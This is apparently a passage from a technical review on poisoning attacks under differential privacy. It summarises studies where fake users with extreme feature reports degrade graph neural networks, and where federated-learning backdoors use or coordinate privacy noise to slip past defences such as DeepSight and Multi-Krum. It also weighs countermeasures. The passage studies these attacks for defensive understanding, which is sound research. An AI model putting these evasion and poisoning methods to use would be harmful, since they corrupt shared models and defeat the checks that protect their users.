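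*Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds fake users to such a system and links them to real ones. The fake users report the most extreme feature values that the privacy mechanism can produce. The attacker knows the mechanism's public settings but nothing about the model or the real users' features, labels or neighbours, which is far less than the adaptive attacker above knows.

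In the main setting, ε was 0.01, there were about 7% as many fake users as real ones, and 9% of the real users each had a link to a fake one. With a standard graph network, accuracy over the whole graph fell from 77.3% to 62.1% on Cora, a network of scientific papers, and from 53.4% to 51.6% on Twitch, a social network. Over six datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points. In one comparison of privacy budgets, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 3% at ε = 1 and 8.4% at ε = 0.01.

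He and colleagues attribute this trend to the smaller share of useful information in noisier features, which gives the malicious features more influence. The mechanism also allows larger values at small ε. For a feature between −1 and 1, the main mechanism can report values up to about 4 at ε = 1 and about 400 at ε = 0.01, before further scaling for the number of features. But honest reports become almost as extreme. At ε = 0.01, their noise has a standard deviation of about 230, more than half the size of a fake report of 400.

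The false links may explain much of the damage at ε = 0.01. Each user reports only one randomly chosen feature at these budgets, and averaging would reduce the noise to 1 only with about 53,000 reports of the same feature. Cora has about two reports per feature, so the features reveal almost nothing. The model's 77% accuracy must therefore come mostly from the pattern of links, which the attacker also corrupts. The fake users have random labels as well. The experiment shows that the combined attack does more harm under stronger privacy, but it does not isolate the effect of the features.

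He and colleagues also examined possible defences by checking whether the attack made neighbours less similar than usual, whether it distorted the graph's communities and whether the fake users stood out when users were grouped by their features. None of these checks revealed a clear anomaly. Verified accounts and trusted hardware might help, but He and colleagues only discuss these options and note that verifying unknown users remains an open problem.

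In the earlier experiments with noisy images, a corrupted worker computed a gradient from the bad images, and clipping limited its influence. In this attack, the worker sends features directly, so the only limit is the mechanism's output range, which widens as ε falls.

### Noise as cover for backdoors

Backdoor attacks give the most direct evidence that noise can hide corruption. Their success rates cannot be compared with the accuracy losses above, because a backdoor targets chosen inputs rather than overall accuracy.

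In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described differential privacy as a very general defence against data poisoning, but noted that the noise can hurt accuracy and that the protection holds only if the attacker is restricted. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a further weakness when workers add the noise themselves. In its main MNIST test, 6 of the 30 workers in each round were corrupted and ε was 5. When the corrupted workers skipped the noise, a defence called DeepSight kept only 4% of their messages, and the backdoor worked on 11% of triggered images. When they added noise as the other workers did, DeepSight kept all their messages, and the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered images.

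Attackers did not always need to add noise to get past a defence. Multi-Krum kept 98% of the corrupted messages sent without noise but only 42% of the honest ones, probably because a message without noise is closer to the honest messages than those messages are to each other.

Li, Wang and colleagues then designed an attack in which the corrupted workers coordinate their noise so that it hides each message but cancels in the average. CafCor uses the same principle to protect honest workers. The attackers do not know whether the server has a defence or how it works. Across four datasets and six defences, the attack succeeded on 90.3% of triggered inputs on average, compared with 57.5% when the corrupted workers added ordinary noise and 51.9% when they added none. The attack was harder to hide when there was less privacy noise to imitate. At ε = 10 on MNIST, Multi-Krum and two other defences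 reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to below 15%, while the other three still failed.

The countermeasures they considered were costly or impractical:

- Randomly discarding some of the messages reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the backdoor's success.
- Adding strong noise at the server cut the success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 88.2% to 11.2%.
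- A strict deadline for messages could exclude attackers who need time to coordinate, but it would also exclude honest workers with slow machines or connections.
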